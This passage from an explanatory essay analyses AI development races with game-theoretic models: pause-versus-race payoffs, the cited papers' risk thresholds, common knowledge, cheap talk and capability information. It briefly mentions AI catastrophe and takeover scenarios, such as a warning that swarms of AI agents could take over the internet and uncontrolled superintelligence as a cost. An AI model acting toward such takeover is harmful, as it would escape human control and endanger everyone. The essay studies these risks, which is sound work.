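So far, each side's payoff has included the full harm of the disaster. A company run for its shareholders counts much less of that harm. The most it can lose is everything it has, so it loses the same amount in extinction as in bankruptcy, and the rest of the harm falls on people who have no share in the profits.

Suppose a company values winning at +1 and being ruined at −1, whether by a rival or a disaster. With a 12% risk, racing alone has an expected value of 0.88 − 0.12 = +0.76, compared with −0.20 when the company counted the full harm of 9. The threshold for an assurance game rises from 10% to 50%. If a rival is racing, the company gets −1 if it pauses and an expected −*q* if it joins. It will therefore join however much risk it adds, unless disaster is certain. This is an extreme case, since executives and employees would die in an extinction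 too and many of them care about other people. But they have to weigh that concern against what the company owes its investors.

Lawsuits normally make companies pay for harm to others, but a court can't collect more than a company owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Competition can improve safety where accidents drive customers away. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many ordinary accidents, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that companies neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous abilities.

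Companies also ignore the harm they do to one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies as AI takes over AI research and comes to surpass human scientists. A disaster at any one of them wipes out all three, but each counts only the loss of its own future value. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. Acting together, the companies would accept another month of delay if it lowered this total by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the benefit, so it requires a reduction of 0.0075. Delay would also reduce its chance of winning the market, which raises the required reduction to 0.083.

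In Gan's main case, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their combined value, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Without a common limit, the chance falls from 75% to 12% if speed no longer affects who wins the market, or to 33% if the contest continues but each company counts all the risk its own research adds. These figures illustrate how the forces combine and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. The common limit takes into account only the companies' own losses, so an agreement that was ideal for the industry could still be too risky for everyone else.

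Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts the balance towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This is the added-risk argument applied to a model where companies also choose how much risk to create.

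Giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but it makes the outcome safer in markets below the critical size and more dangerous in markets above it. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few companies, because they might cut safety work as well as speed. Merging companies, or starting a cautious public project that leads private ones to be more careful, can sometimes help. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that competition can also make companies wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. Premature deployment becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike.

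The models disagree about whether one company can slow the others by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable promise to invest more in safety and move more slowly should lead competitors to slow down too, and can leave every company better off. In Gan's model, competitors respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each company would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary, where they barely respond. A large slowdown by one company makes the others slow down only partway, so the total risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.

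A company caught in such a race can gain from a rule that also restrains its rivals. Even if it cares only about profit, it could sincerely want the whole industry to slow down while racing as fast as it can until that happens. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that public calls for regulation therefore need not be acts of public-minded restraint. They also need not be attempts to shut out competitors, which is what David Sacks suspected in September.

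## What if informed actors accept different amounts of risk?

Two sides can agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about whether winning is worth the risk. One side that thinks it is worth it is enough to start a race. In the earlier numerical example with *p* = 20%, two sides that valued winning at 1 could keep a joint pause. Suppose now that winning is worth 3 to B, nothing else changes, and both sides know all the payoffs.

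If B races alone, it has an 80% chance of a win worth 3 and a 20% chance of a disaster worth −9, so its expected payoff is 2.40 − 1.80 = +0.60. If both race, B has a 40% chance of winning safely, a 40% chance of losing safely, which is worth −1, and the same 20% chance of disaster, so its expected payoff is 1.20 − 0.40 − 1.80 = −1.00.

| *p* = 20%, winning is worth 3 to B | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
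| A pauses | 0, 0 | −2.60, +0.60 |
| A races | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.00 |

Racing is now dominant for B. A would pause if B did, but A can infer that B will race, so A races too (−1.80 for racing against −2.60 for pausing). Both end up worse off than in a joint pause. Warning B about the danger would not change B's choice, because B already knows the correct risk. By the switch-point formula, B stops wanting to race alone only when *p* exceeds 25%, compared with 10% for A.

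B need not value winning more than A does. If B valued winning at 1 and counted a disaster as a loss of 3, its threshold would also be 25%, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between those two values.

When actors have unequal thresholds, progress in safety can also make disaster more likely. At *p* = 30%, racing alone is worth −0.60 to B, so a joint pause is an equilibrium. If safety research then cuts *p* to 20%, B has a reason to break the pause and A has a reason to follow, and a world that was waiting safely now faces a 20% chance of disaster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

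### Money, medicine and age

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much the acceptable risk from AI depends on the satisfaction people get from becoming richer. He imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should run this AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If satisfaction instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, society should stop much sooner, in one case after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones made up the annual risk for illustration, and the results are so sensitive to it that at 2% a year, society shouldn't use the AI at all in any of his cases.

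Expected medical advances change the acceptable risk more than expected wealth does. In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. If the satisfaction people get from consumption has a ceiling, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% when AI brings growth of 10% a year, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk with the same growth rises to 29%. Extra years of life can make up for a risk of death in a way that extra money can't. So two governments that agree on the danger and the economic benefits could still differ about sixfold in the risk they would accept, if only one of them expects AI to halve the death rate.

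Jones also noted that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble than rich people. By this reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, unless they want something other than consumption.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the medical argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. An immediate launch would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that threshold would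 be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom usually finds that a delay of months or a few years is best, but the ideal delay differs from person to person. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and that someone cares only about living to see the new medicine. Launching now gives them an 80% chance of seeing it, while waiting gives them a 90% chance if they survive the delay. Anyone with more than an 11% chance of dying within ten years should therefore want to launch now, and a healthy young person should want to wait. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer earlier dates.

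An impatient leader may accept either more or less AI risk than a patient one. In Bostrom's model, a person who cares less about the distant future gives less weight to centuries of extra life and so waits longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they want it sooner. Jones found a similar reversal in the case of infinite consumption. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate.

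How much risk people accept also depends on their moral views. Bostrom counted only the interests of people already alive, so his 97% figure gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Age alone doesn't determine how much risk someone will accept, since an older person may care about a grandchild. Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote about his own chances of reaching 65 in *Full speed ahead*, and he still called the accelerationism he saw in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent".

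### What the heads of AI companies have said

Reports from 2026 give some indication of how large these leaders think the danger is. In July, Altman declined to give a probability that AI would wipe out humanity but said it probably wouldn't, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (9 September 2026) reported, without dating either figure, that Musk had put the chance of doom at around 20% and that Amodei had estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. On 12 September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

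The percentages aren't directly comparable. Scribner pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gave a range of 10% to 20% in August, said that anyone offering such a number was making a wild guess.

Even precise risk estimates would not be enough, because none of these statements gives the largest risk the speaker would accept. Someone who believes the risk is 20% would join a pause if he had A's values and break it if he had B's. A person can also see both a large danger and a large benefit. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) set out to confront the risks of powerful AI but also recalled his earlier suggestion that it could bring enormous advances in biology and neuroscience.

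Profit can also raise the risk a company accepts, since a company that counts only its own losses ignores most of the harm. Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). His statement is about how the company should decide, and it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Ideology could similarly raise the risk a government accepts, because leaders who think that only their own political system should shape the future will put a very high value on winning.

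### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Two states with identical values can still accept different risks if one is ahead. Roussel and colleagues show this with a model of two states that depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead, which determines each side's chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
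- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, and is the same for both sides.
- Technological uncertainty makes the result of the race harder to predict.

The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A pause in this model slows a state down but doesn't end the contest, so somebody still wins after a joint pause. Each side may therefore break the pause because it fears a rival's victory, whereas in our example a joint pause removes that threat.

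Each state will pause if its rival pauses once *C*, the harm from a catastrophe, exceeds one threshold, and will pause even if its rival races once *C* exceeds a higher one. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two levels, the thresholds are 5.18*r* − 1 and 19.73*r* − 1, respectively. Because the laggard's rival is ahead, *r* is larger for the laggard than for the leader, so a catastrophe has to be much worse before the laggard will pause.

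The states end up in one of four regions, depending on *C* and the gap. The table gives the values of *C* for two equal states, and for a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

| Region | Equilibrium | Equal states | 90% frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 0.97 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.59 to 8.86 | None |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | None | 0.97 to 3.66 |
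| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.66 |

If a catastrophe is twice as bad for each side as a safe win is good (*C* = 2), two equal states that trust each other can keep a joint pause, but not if one has a 90% chance of winning. By racing while the leader stays paused, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%, and it accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe to do so. The leader could restore its 90% chance by racing too, but this would triple the chance of catastrophe to 15%, so it prefers to stay paused. The laggard has less to lose from gambling because it will probably be beaten if it stays paused, not because it is more reckless by nature.

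A large lead can make a joint pause more likely. If *C* is 5, two equal states might race or pause depending on trust, but a 90% frontrunner and its rival will both pause. Lower stakes also help. For equal states, a joint pause becomes possible when *C* reaches 1.59. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers that threshold to 0.81, and doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one side always wins in their equations, so the variable measures how weakly ability and speed decide the winner.

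The model is too simple to show which region the United States and China are in. It gives a racing laggard the same 15% risk as a racing leader, although a desperate laggard might cut more corners. It also omits differences in the perceived cost of catastrophe, which are left for later work. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the research for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. It argues that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, citing open letters, polls and new government institutes. But people may worry more about AI because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse.

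### More developers, and more chances that one will go ahead

As the number of developers grows, so does the chance that at least one will find the risk acceptable, even if all of them want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which any member can start a project that affects everyone. Each member goes ahead if its own estimate of the project's value is positive, so the highest estimate decides what happens, even if the group's average estimate is quite accurate. Suppose the true value is −1 and each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single member would then wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

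The same problem can prevent an agreement. If a pause needs everyone's consent, the member who favors it least can block it for the others.

Sharing information may reduce the errors, but Bostrom and colleagues observed that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. They proposed that each member should become more cautious as the group grows, since someone who is alone in favour of a project has probably overestimated its value. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. This remedy corrects for errors of judgement, but it wouldn't restrain B in our example, because B has made no error and wants the prize more.

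*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that the 2016 paper concedes history doesn't support this advice. That is a fair criticism of a general rule against acting alone. It carries less weight for a technology whose first serious failure could be the last, because the historical record couldn't include such a failure.

Competition also tends to put the developer most willing to accept risk in front. Suppose five developers all put the risk at 20%, but four would accept only a lower risk and the fifth would accept up to 25%. If the four slow down, the fifth takes the lead. Similarly, when worried employees leave a company, the people who remain can be those more willing to continue. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that the researcher's warning followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns.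 But the researcher hadn't left, and Amodei runs a leading company despite his own high estimate. Some of the people who continue may be very worried but think a rival would be worse.

Restraint can still benefit the other developers when one refuses to take part. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players and defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. Those outside the group gain more, and the members may resent them, but the members are still better off than if nobody had shown restraint.

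Suppose each of five developers adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which everyone would lose 9. Each developer that pauses then saves every developer, including itself, an expected 0.18. If a developer loses 0.50 in business by pausing, none will pause alone. Three developers pausing together each gain 0.54 and lose 0.50, so *k* is 3. Now suppose one of the five values winning more and would lose 1.00 by pausing. It will never join, because even a pause by all five would save it only 0.90. The other four can pause without it, each with a net gain of 0.22.

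This works only if every racer adds its own share of the danger. If all the danger comes from whoever finishes first, as in the two-sided example, the four would be worse off for holding back, and the fifth would still expose them to the same disaster. Schelling saw the same difficulty in whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile for the others, however many of them practice it. A group well ahead of the holdout can still slow down until the holdout catches up, which is the limit Amodei proposed.

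## If both sides would rather pause, why might they race anyway?

Two sides that both prefer a joint pause may still race if neither is confident enough that the other will pause. At a 12% chance of disaster, the numerical example is an assurance game. Each side's payoff is 0 if both pause, −0.20 if it races alone, −1.08 if both race, and −1.96 if it pauses while the other races.

If B pauses, A gains 0.20 by pausing too. If B races, A loses 0.88 by pausing. A should therefore pause only if it thinks B is at least 4.4 times as likely to pause as to race, which means a confidence of 81%. For any value of *p*, the confidence A needs is

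(1 − *p*) / (9*p*).

| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed that the other side will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 18.2% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the safer bet in such a game the risk-dominant choice. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the choice that does better when the other side is equally likely to race or pause. Racing is risk-dominant when *p* is between 10% and about 18%, even though both sides know a joint pause would be better for both. Above that range, pausing is risk-dominant.

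The severity of losing had no effect on the 10% switch point, but it does affect how confident each side must be that the other will pause. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, the confidence needed at *p* = 20% rises from 44% to 62%, and racing stays risk-dominant until *p* reaches 25%. Warnings about how terrible defeat would be can therefore make a joint pause harder to reach, even though they give neither side a reason to break one.

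A side needs less confidence that its rival will also pause if it can watch the rival and change course, because it then loses less if the rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh analyzed a case where a company slightly ahead of its rival can earn 0.345 by racing throughout, measured against its starting rate of profit. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, it resumes racing and earns 0.340. If the rival slows down too, their formulas give it about 0.370. The company should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will follow.

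### Small errors about the danger

So far, both sides have known *p* exactly. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games with two players and two choices in which each player instead observes the payoffs with a small private error. They found that as the errors shrink towards zero, step-by-step reasoning forces both players into the risk-dominant outcome.

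Suppose that each side makes its own estimate of *p*, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each knows how the other's estimate arises but can't see it. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. A side whose estimate is below 10% races, because it thinks racing is better whatever its rival does.
2. A side whose estimate is just above 10% thinks there is almost a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is below 10%. It would need to be nearly certain of a pause, so it races. The same argument covers every estimate up to about 11.4%.
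3. Each side now expects its rival to race at any estimate below 11.4%. This makes pausing too risky at slightly higher estimates, and the cutoff rises to about 12.5%.
4. The cutoff keeps rising until it reaches about 18%, where a 50% chance that the rival will pause is enough.

If the true risk is 14%, both sides will still race, even though both will almost certainly have estimates well above 10% and each will be almost sure that the other does too. More accurate estimates don't help, because however small the errors are, a side whose estimate is at the cutoff still thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below the cutoff as above it.

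In our example, this reasoning rules out a joint pause below 18% but doesn't rule out a joint race above it. Carlsson and van Damme's full result also requires cases at the other extreme, where restraint is best whatever the rival does. Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) explains the result with two investors. Each earns *θ* if both invest, *θ* − 1 if they invest alone, and 0 if they stay out. Investing is dominant if *θ* is above 1, and staying out is dominant if *θ* is below 0. Reasoning inward from these two extremes leads each investor to invest only if their estimate of *θ* is above ½.

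In the AI example, no level of risk is high enough to make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does, because racing is always the better reply to a rival that races. There would be such a level if a second racer added enough danger. Reasoning down from the highest risks would then also be possible, and it would rule out a joint race wherever pausing was risk-dominant.

### A hundred confirmations can be too few

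In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that an unreliable channel can have the same effect even when nobody makes errors about the payoffs. To adapt his argument to our example, suppose *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 12%, and only A finds out which. If it is 12%, A's computer automatically emails B, B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

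If *p* is 5%, A races. If B receives nothing, it is 99% sure that *p* is 5%, so it races too. If A knows that *p* is 12% but has received no reply, either its message got lost or B's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely (50.3%), because B's computer can send a confirmation only if the message arrives. So from A's perspective, there is at least a 50.3% chance that B will race. A would need to be 81% confident that B will pause before pausing itself, so it races.

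B has the same problem if it receives A's message, confirms it and hears nothing more. Its confirmation probably got lost, in which case A never received a reply and will race. The same reasoning applies however long the exchange continues. The computers send 100 messages on average, yet neither side pauses. Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge about what the other side knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many layers.

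The result depends on racing being risk-dominant. If the two possible values of *p* were 5% and 20%, A could pause after sending a single message, because the chance that B had received it would be 49.7%, and A needs only 44%. The result also depends on the possibility that *p* is 5%, where the chain of reasoning begins, and on both sides following that chain to the end. Rubinstein found the result paradoxical because it is hard to imagine real people refusing to cooperate after so many confirmations.

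Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination can still fail in some less artificial versions, where messages have more realistic timing or where more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Heads of AI companies who met only in small groups could have this problem even if every meeting went well.

### A small chance of a committed racer

Two sides can agree exactly on the danger and still doubt each other's aims. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that even a very small doubt of this kind can make an arms race certain.

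In one model, two countries each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains *μ*, minus its cost of building, and the other loses *d*. Only the country itself knows its cost. A country whose cost is below *μ* is a committed racer, which builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other country would rather neither side built, but would build if it were sure that its rival would.

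Suppose that *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1.25% of countries are then committed racers. But when the chance of facing an armed rival is 1.25%, every country with a cost below 0.22 builds, which raises the share that build to 2.8%. At 2.8%, countries with costs up to 0.38 build too, and the share rises to 4.7%. After 14 such steps, every country builds. All of them, including the committed racers, would have been better off if neither side had built.

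Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens however rare committed racers are, provided that

*F*(*x*) × *d* ≥ *x* for every possible cost *x*,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of countries whose cost is *x* or less. This means that there must be enough countries at every level of cost for fear to spread from each level to the next. If 98% of countries had costs close to 5 and the rest were committed racers, the spread would stop immediately. A 2% chance of facing an armed rival is enough to make a country build only if its cost is below 0.3.

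Each side also has to be unsure of the other's cost of arming. If everyone knows one country's cost, and it isn't very low, restraint can be an equilibrium again. This model therefore differs from a game of complete information in that neither side knows how much the other wants to arm. Common knowledge of the danger wouldn't remove that uncertainty. In the AI example, a developer might know that *p* is 20% without knowing whether its rival values winning at 1 or at 3, and a rival that values it at 3 is a committed racer.

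Other models have more hopeful results. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that watch each other's progress and suspect that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is high, the probability that two rational companies race forever shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is crazy, so halving those odds cuts the probability to about a quarter. The results probably differ because the companies in this model are either rational or crazy. Baliga and Sjöström pointed out that an earlier arms race model with only two types of state had no contagion, because there were no intermediate types through which fear could spread.

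Fear spreads only if each side responds to aggression with aggression, as both do in the AI example. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds, in a later model of bargaining, that countries respond this way when conflict would do little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, a country backs down when its rival is more aggressive.

### Can the two sides talk their way out?

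An obvious remedy is for each side to promise to pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that such a promise may be worthless even when both sides would like to keep it. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reproduced the game that Aumann used:

| | Other cooperates | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Play safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player who intends to play safe gets 8 if the other player cooperates and 7 if the other also plays safe. Players will therefore promise to cooperate whatever they intend to do, and Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". The same applies in the AI example. When *p* = 12% and A secretly plans to race, A gets −0.20 if B believes its promise and pauses, but −1.08 if B races.

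Harsanyi and Selten had considered both how good an equilibrium was for the players and how risky it was, but in 1995 Harsanyi wrote that the argument had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. If A expects B to believe its promise, A does best by keeping it, because the payoff is 0 for a joint pause and −0.20 for racing alone. This makes the promise self-committing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma A would do better by breaking it. But B has to believe the promise before A has a reason to keep it. Charness observed that both views are internally consistent and that the outcome depends on what people believe.

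Farrell had also suggested that timing matters. Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses an action before a message, but less clear if the message comes first. Charness's experiments broadly supported this distinction. A developer that has already committed its computing power to a new training run would still have a strong incentive to promise restraint, so its rivals would have little reason to believe it. The promise would be more informative if the developer made it before deciding on the run.

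Even a slight dislike of lying could make promises credible. Charness noted that a 1996 model by Sjaak Hurkens predicts successful cooperation when one player speaks and a false message lowers that player's payoff even slightly. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) has a related result for rival states. Talk conveys nothing in its basic model, but becomes partly informative if sending a message lowers the payoff slightly more for some types of state than for others.

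Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can work without any such cost if the two sides are unsure of each other's aims. In their model, each country announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before it decides whether to build. The simplest arrangement would be for aggressive countries to say Hawk and peaceful ones to say Dove, but this fails because a committed racer would rather pass as a Dove. Their solution divides countries into three groups:

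- Normal countries, the large majority when committed racers are rare, say Dove. They hold back if they hear Dove and build if they hear Hawk.
- Fairly tough countries say Hawk. They hold back if they hear Hawk and build if they hear Dove.
- Very tough countries, including all the committed racers, say Dove and build anyway.

A fairly tough country says "Hawk" because it wants to know what its rival will do. If the rival also says "Hawk", both hold back, and if the rival says "Dove", both build, so a country that says "Hawk" always ends up doing the same as its rival. Saying "Dove" would leave it unsure whether it faced a normal country or a very tough one.

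This separates the fairly tough countries, through which fear had spread, from the rest. A normal country that hears "Dove" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough, and very tough countries are rare enough that it can accept the risk of facing one. If committed racers are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, though a very tough country will occasionally exploit a normal one.

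Baliga and Sjöström compared these groups with historical leaders. Winston Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was a sincere Dove message, which Germany rejected. In 1935, Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's but did not intend to keep the agreement, and Britain could not tell from his words alone that he was an insincere Dove. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later reached successful arms control agreements with it.

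This solution should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, it works when the gain from arming alone is small. Baliga and Sjöström said it is irrelevant if moving first brings such a large advantage that each side has a reason to strike whatever the other does, and many people expect the first developer of powerful AI to gain an enormous advantage. Second, even in the model, talk makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and builds weapons, and another in which talk prevents an arms race only about half the time.

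### What common knowledge of the danger adds

A public announcement can succeed where private messages fail, even if either side might miss it. Suppose a government publishes proof that *p* is 12%, and each side has a 95% chance of seeing it. A side that sees it is 95% sure that the other has seen it too. If the other side has seen it, it is equally sure about the first, and so on through every further layer. Since 95% is more than the 81% each side needs, there is an equilibrium in which any side that sees the announcement pauses. In the email game, by contrast, one side is always unsure whether its last message arrived.

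Under the general rule Morris and Shin describe, a joint pause can be an equilibrium without perfect common knowledge of the payoffs. It is enough for both sides to believe with sufficient probability that the payoffs are as described, to believe with the same probability that the other believes it, and so on without end. At *p* = 12%, that probability is 81%. A public statement such as *Pacing the Frontier* might create this kind of shared belief.

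Shared information has to be accurate compared with what each side knows privately. In Morris and Shin's version with many investors, suppose the public estimate of *θ* has a typical error of 0.1. If the typical private error is 0.04, investing and staying out can both be equilibria for some values of the public estimate. If the private error falls to 0.03, there is only one equilibrium, because investors rely more on their own estimates and each has to worry about what the others have seen. By the same reasoning, AI companies that improved their private risk assessments without improving the published ones could make a joint pause harder to sustain when racing is risk-dominant.

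But even when information is public, racing together remains an equilibrium. People pay attention to public news partly because they know others have seen it, and such news can lead developers to pause together or race together. Morris and Shin cite work by Chwe on Super Bowl advertising, which found that sellers of products people want to use together, such as computers and beer, pay extra to reach viewers who know how large the audience is. If news that AI is dangerous arrives with news that every developer is speeding up, each developer has good reason to expect the others to race.

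Common knowledge that *p* is 12% therefore makes a joint pause possible but does not guarantee it. At 12%, a developer that is 70% confident its rival will pause should still race, although it would pause if *p* were 15%.

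## Does knowing more about rivals' progress make the race safer?

Learning about a rival's progress can make a race safer if the rival is far behind, and more dangerous if it is close. Learning that a rival has slowed down matters more for keeping a joint pause than learning how far along it is.

In the numerical example, the chance of disaster was fixed, but real developers partly choose it by deciding how much speed to give up for safety. Suppose they all understand this trade-off equally well and differ only in what they know about who is ahead.

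### How a lead pays for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a model of this choice that several later papers extend. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its performance is *c* − *s*, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest performance builds the AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

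A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds another team winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The payoffs in our example (+1, −1 and −9) correspond to an enmity of 0.2, because losing is a fifth of the way from winning to disaster.

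Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore won't overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than *e*.

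With an enmity of 0.2, teams mind a disaster five times as much as they mind losing. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.4, for a payoff of 0.4, and it gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.5). The leader therefore wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would choose complete safety, but with a lead of 0.02, the chance of disaster would be 90%. Even teams that mind a disaster this much more than losing take enormous risks when they know they are nearly level.

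No team in this model can pause or drop out, so somebody always builds the AI. The model is about how carefully they build it.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. The table uses their formulas for the overall chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

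| Capabilities are | Enmity 0.2, two teams | Enmity 0.2, five teams | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Privately known | 12.0% | 9.8% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Public | 9.7% | 21.9% | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case. With two teams, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it adds a point of disaster risk in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. The extra chance of winning is worth less than the added risk unless enmity is at its maximum, where the two are equal. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The case does not describe companies that already sell advanced systems well.

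When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks. The most capable team still wins, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is less likely with more teams. At an enmity of 0.2, this makes five teams slightly safer than two. At an enmity of 1, the extra competition outweighs this effect, and the risk with five teams is double the risk with two.

When capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks if the second team is close behind. Adding teams always increases the danger because it makes a close second more likely.

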